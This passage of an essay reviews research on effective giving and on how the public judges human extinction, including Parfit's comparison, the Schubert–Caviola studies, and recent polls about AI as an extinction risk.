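By June 2026, Giving Multiplier had processed 15,322 donations worth $6.07 million, of which $3.87 million, or 64%, went to recommended charities. Annual donations fell in 2022 and 2023 but reached about $1.8 million in 2025, which is still only about $3 for every $1 million Americans gave that year. Caviola and Greene acknowledge that the site isn't a controlled experiment. Donors said 65% of the early money wouldn't have gone to the recommended charities otherwise, but nobody can check this. The site also attracts people who are already willing to split their donations, so its results don't show what the average donor would do.

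### Whether the preferences are mistakes

A donor who gives to the hospice that cared for their mother may know that a malaria charity saves more lives. Loyalty, fairness and closeness to a community are arguably good reasons to give rather than obstacles. The 2021 review leaves this moral question open, but it presents several philosophical arguments for giving effectively and none against.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man about to lose both arms. A stranger can save one arm or both, and either would require the same great sacrifice. Parfit thought the stranger had no duty to make that sacrifice, but that it would be perverse to make it and save only one arm. Theron Pummer applies similar reasoning to charity. He argues that even if people have no duty to give, those who do give should choose an effective charity, because giving up a favorite charity is a small loss to the donor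 compared with what others gain.

Parfit's case is easy to accept because saving the second arm harms nobody, but moving a gift from the hospice to a malaria charity leaves the hospice's patients with less. William MacAskill's example of a firefighter who can reach either one child or ten is closer to the donor's choice, since different children would survive. But the firefighter has no tie to any of them and, like the president of the medical center, has a job that requires impartiality. If the one child were the firefighter's own, many people would excuse saving that child.

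Oddly, Pummer's conclusion that giving is optional but must be effective also implies that it is acceptable to give nothing but wrong to give to the hospice, although the hospice's patients would clearly prefer the gift.

The objection is therefore strong for donors with a real tie to a cause, but much weaker for those who avoid a charity because of its overhead or support disaster relief because they believe it saves more lives. These donors are failing by their own standard, and the experiments suggest that many would change their minds if they knew more.

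Critics such as the philosopher Iason Gabriel also object that effective altruists favor causes whose results are easy to measure and neglect others, such as changing political or economic systems. Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow concede that they studied only cases where effectiveness is relatively easy to compare, and don't know how people would respond to a supposedly effective charity working for systemic change. Their results are most convincing for choices between health charities, and provide little evidence about a donor who supports a campaign for land reform because it might do more good than any clinic.

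### Real gifts and replications

In the 2020 studies, all donations were hypothetical and participants, unlike real donors, couldn't refuse to give. Berman worries that information about effectiveness could reduce giving by weakening people's emotional connection to a cause. "This comparison kills the moment", he says of donors in the Association for Psychological Science's *The “Warm Glow” of Giving May Overshadow Doing the Greatest Good*.

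Caviola and Greene's experiments were more realistic, because participants could keep the money and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen person's decision. There, 17.7% chose the deworming charity, less than half the 40% in Study 2b. The stakes may explain part of the difference, but these participants had also just named a favorite charity, which probably made that charity harder to abandon. Nationality matters too, since 42.1% of Indian participants in a follow-up chose the effective charity.

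In a replication with 1,403 Americans, Chan and Feldman repeated experiments from 2011 and again found that people favor charities in their own country, avoid apparent waste, and split donations even when this does less good. These were also survey tasks, so they confirm the preferences but don't show how strongly those preferences affect real gifts.

The evidence on identifiable victims is much weaker. According to the 2021 review, a single identifiable victim often attracts more support than a large number of anonymous ones. But *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. The five experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) found that identifiable victims produced stronger feelings but not larger donations, whereas unit asking increased donations.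 Even in Study 1b, the average participant chose the larger group without any correction. People may well feel more for a single victim, but this doesn't seem to be a major reason they give ineffectively.

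## How people judge human extinction, and whether the findings on giving carry over

Many effective altruists think that preventing human extinction could do even more good than the best health charities, because extinction would end humanity's future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied whether the public sees extinction this way. In their preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad, and most felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it. It is harder to say how much worse extinction would be than a catastrophe that some people survive.

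### Parfit's comparison

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that going from peace to 99% dead is a greater loss than going from 99% to 100%. Parfit thought the second loss was greater, because humanity could recover from anything short of extinction.

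Schubert and colleagues replaced "peace", which has pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe", left out the cause of the deaths, and lowered the near-extinction toll to 80% to make recovery more plausible. In their terms, a participant finds extinction uniquely bad if they think going from 80% to 100% dead is a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to 80% dead.

With a world population of 8 billion, near-extinction kills 6.4 billion people. Going on to extinction kills the other 1.6 billion and also prevents all future lives. If F is the number of future lives, and each counts as much as a present one, extinction is uniquely bad when

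1.6 billion + F > 6.4 billion,

which means when F is above 4.8 billion. This is not many. If the population stayed at 1.6 billion and everyone lived to 80, there would be 20 million births a year, and 4.8 billion after 240 years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of humanity's potential is 10 quadrillion future lives. On that estimate, extinction would be uniquely bad even if a future life counted for only a millionth as much as a present one.

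However, the calculation assumes that the survivors recover. Suppose there is a probability q that they die out anyway. Near-extinction then costs 6.4 billion + qF lives in expectation, and going on to extinction costs another 1.6 billion + (1 − q)F. Extinction is uniquely bad only if

(1 − 2q)F > 4.8 billion,

which is impossible if q is one half or more. Someone who cares deeply about the long-term future could therefore deny that extinction is uniquely bad, simply because they doubt that humanity would recover from losing 80% of its people.

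### What people answered

Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Most ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, and the researchers then asked these participants which of the two losses was greater. Different groups read different versions of the scenario. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
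| Control: the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| Control, with a reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a utopian future unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% |

Parfit correctly predicted that most people would not share his view, as only about a fifth of the control groups did. Every other version raised the share significantly, except sterilization in the US sample (p = .059). Some test statistics printed for the British sample don't match the counts, but the percentages do. For example, the value for utopia against control is printed as 30.3 but should be about 120, which understates the effect.

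Among Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 77% in the utopian one. But a third of the students in the control group did not answer this question, because they had ranked the outcomes in a different order.

Schubert and colleagues expected people to feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans, and less about infertility than about death, while still caring about the loss of a species. They conclude that people in the control version focus on the immediate deaths, and by that measure near-extinction is almost as bad as extinction. This is plausible, but another possible explanation is that people value zebras mainly as a species and humans mainly as individuals. The sterilization version may also work partly by reminding people of the future, because it draws attention to children who will never exist.

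The researchers also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Existential risks include extinction and other events that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In the control version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking (86%) found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgment may be a key motive for working on the problem. But they recruited these people through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, where many had probably already met Parfit's argument. Some may have adopted the judgment after joining.

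### Whether people overlook the future

The reminder roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the study, Schubert (2018) points out that the reminder added no new information, since anyone could have worked out that extinction means having no future. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concludes that people's original judgment "wasn't particularly stable". Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which may mean that careful thought favors Parfit's view.

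The reminder was one-sided, though. It asked participants, in bold type, to consider the long-term consequences, and some may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. A reminder of the victims' suffering would have been a useful comparison, but when an audience member suggested something similar, Schubert said the researchers hadn't considered it. Even after the reminder, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans didn't find extinction uniquely bad, so forgetting about the future can't be the whole explanation.

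The utopia text is harder to interpret because it changes several things at once. It describes a future that is very long and better than today in every way, guarantees that humanity recovers from near-extinction, and adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Schubert calls it "a very strong manipulation". The guarantee alone could change the answer of someone who had doubted that humanity would recover.

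Schubert thinks pessimism may be one of the main reasons people don't consider extinction more important. In the preliminary survey, participants expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future considered extinction worse (r = .51). Schubert finds this encouraging, since information can correct pessimism more easily than it can change a moral conviction. But his evidence that people are too pessimistic is mostly past economic growth, which is a weak guide to the very distant future.

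Some people may also have considered the future and given it little weight. In their book, Schubert and Caviola discuss the person-affecting view, which holds that an act can be good only if it helps particular people. On this view, creating new people is morally neutral, so F has no weight and the 6.4 billion deaths in near-extinction are the greater loss. Other philosophers give special weight to preventing suffering, or think the future might be so bad that it would be better if it never came.

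Schubert and Caviola doubt that the person-affecting view explains much, because participants in a study by Caviola and others thought, on average, that adding happy people makes the world better. In the 2019 survey, however, the average answer to a similar question was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of future value, and that this doesn't represent most people's values. The control groups' answers support this objection, but the effect of the reminder weakens it.

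### How likely extinction would have to be

Caviola later returned to the subject without Schubert. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans how likely extinction is in the next 100 years. The median answer was 5%, close to the 6% that 80 experts had given in an earlier survey. The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be society's top priority. The median threshold was 30%, and 71% of participants gave a threshold above their own estimate of the risk. Among 143 people in China, the median estimate was 15% and the median threshold was 40%.

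A required likelihood of 30% is very high, because a 30% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, even without counting future generations. But answers to these questions depend heavily on wording. In an older study, only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years, whereas DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) describes research in which a third of Americans expected the world to end in their lifetimes.

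The priority people give to preventing extinction also depends on how they are asked. In the first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction prevention came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes. Unlike agreeing with a statement, ranking an issue highly means putting others lower. Participants also disagreed widely about where to rank extinction prevention. The standard deviation of its ranks was 2.73, compared with 2.29 if everyone had ranked the issues at random, so many people must have put it near the top or near the bottom.

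Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to be the top priority. This exercise lowered the median required likelihood for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. That is a small adjustment, since the world has 8,000 times as many people as the city. Someone who reasoned purely by expected deaths and answered 20% for the city would answer 0.0025% for the world. The exercise also didn't significantly change participants' priorities. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritize other issues) to +3 (strongly prioritize extinction prevention), the average was 0.54 without the exercise and 0.64 with it.

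Another 568 Americans took part in an experiment in which some received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. They learned to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, and 85% of them solved at least two of three practice problems. Their priorities were the same as those of untrained participants, and they required about the same likelihood of extinction to make it the top priority (20% against 22%). But the training reduced their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%, so fewer of them thought extinction likely enough to be the top priority.

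Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their data give some reason to doubt this. Untrained participants in the second experiment averaged −0.68 on the scale, compared with +0.54 for the control group in the first, a much larger difference than either intervention produced. Participants in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would kill everyone, which may have made extinction more vivid.

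The training also left out how much an effort would reduce the risk, which matters a great deal for priorities. If $10 billion lowered the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 800,000 of today's 8 billion people in expectation, at $12,500 each, more than twice GiveWell's figure for mosquito nets. If the same money lowered the probability by 0.1 points, the cost would be only $1,250 per life. Although 92% of the first American sample thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, the researchers didn't ask by how much. A participant who doubted that anyone knows how to spend the money well could accept everything in the training and still put healthcare first.

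### More recent surveys

Coleman and colleagues collected their data between July 2022 and March 2024. Worry about AI has grown since then, though not in all groups. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals who worry that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (45% to 44%).

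The worry has not made AI a top political issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). More than nine in ten of that 27% left AI out of their top two. In an October poll that let people name more issues, 35% included AI among the most important for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 69% for health care (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

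Most people also think of other causes of extinction before AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans could pick up to three likely causes, and 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), 58% of British adults mentioned climate change when listing causes unprompted, and only 9% mentioned AI.

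People can support action on a risk even if they give it low priority. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

### What carries over from giving

People favor causes that are close to them in time as well as in space. Schubert and Caviola describe a study by Caviola, Amanda Geiser and Joshua Lewis in which 65.5% of participants chose to donate $100 to a charity for present problems such as poverty, and 34.5% chose one for future-oriented causes such as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Among people who had first imagined what someone living 200 years from now would want, 47.5% chose the future-oriented charity. These choices don't measure only concern for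 future people, since a pandemic or a nuclear war could also kill people alive today. Some participants may also have trusted the present-focused charity to achieve more. But Schubert and Caviola are probably right that the future is even harder to keep in mind than distant countries, because people can't see footage of it.

The weak response to scale also carries over. Donors hardly reacted to how much more effective one charity was than another, and people who compared a city with the whole world lowered the likelihood they required by far too little. People also focus on immediate victims in both fields, although in extinction the victims are billions of anonymous people, so this focus isn't the appeal of a single identifiable person.

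False beliefs seem to matter less in people's judgments of extinction than in their giving. Donors greatly underestimate how much charities differ, but the American public's median estimate of extinction risk is about the same as the experts'. Correcting donors' misconceptions led many of them to choose a better charity, whereas lowering how likely people thought extinction had to be before preventing it should be a top priority didn't change their priorities.

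The biggest difference is that donors choose where their own money goes, while no one person decides how much the world spends on preventing extinction. The median American in the 2022 survey thought that 2% of global income goes to reducing extinction risks and that 11% should. Few participants probably had a clear idea of either amount, but they evidently wanted far more spending than they thought there was. If the public already wants more spending, public attitudes probably don't fully explain why it is low.

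### Why societies spend so little

Economists have a simpler explanation, which Schubert and colleagues mention in their introduction. Reducing extinction risk is a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a program costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country with 4% of the world's population gets about $4 billion of that, so it loses $6 billion if it pays alone. Every country would rather let others pay, so the program may never start. Future generations could gain the most, but they can't contribute or vote.

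Free-riding could lead governments to neglect extinction risks even if everyone found extinction uniquely bad. Public attitudes probably still matter, because voters who cared enough could push their governments to cooperate. But in the 2026 polls, most people approved of precautions without making them a priority, which gives politicians little reason to take on a difficult problem. No experiment has measured how much of the neglect comes from free-riding and how much from psychology.

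The neglect may also not last. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) argued that forecasters too often expect people to "sleepwalk" into disaster, doing too little to prevent it. Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution. Schubert suggested that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and that people confuse predictions with warnings about what will happen if nobody acts. If he is right, low spending today is weak evidence of what societies will do once a danger is obvious. But he picked his examples by hand, and a commenter offered the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis as counterexamples. Schubert then added that sleepwalking is more likely when a disaster comes too fast, is hard to see coming, seems less pressing than everyday concerns, or involves conflict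 or free-riding. Several of these conditions fit extinction risks well. He also warned that predicting people will avert a disaster can make them complacent, and so make the prediction false.
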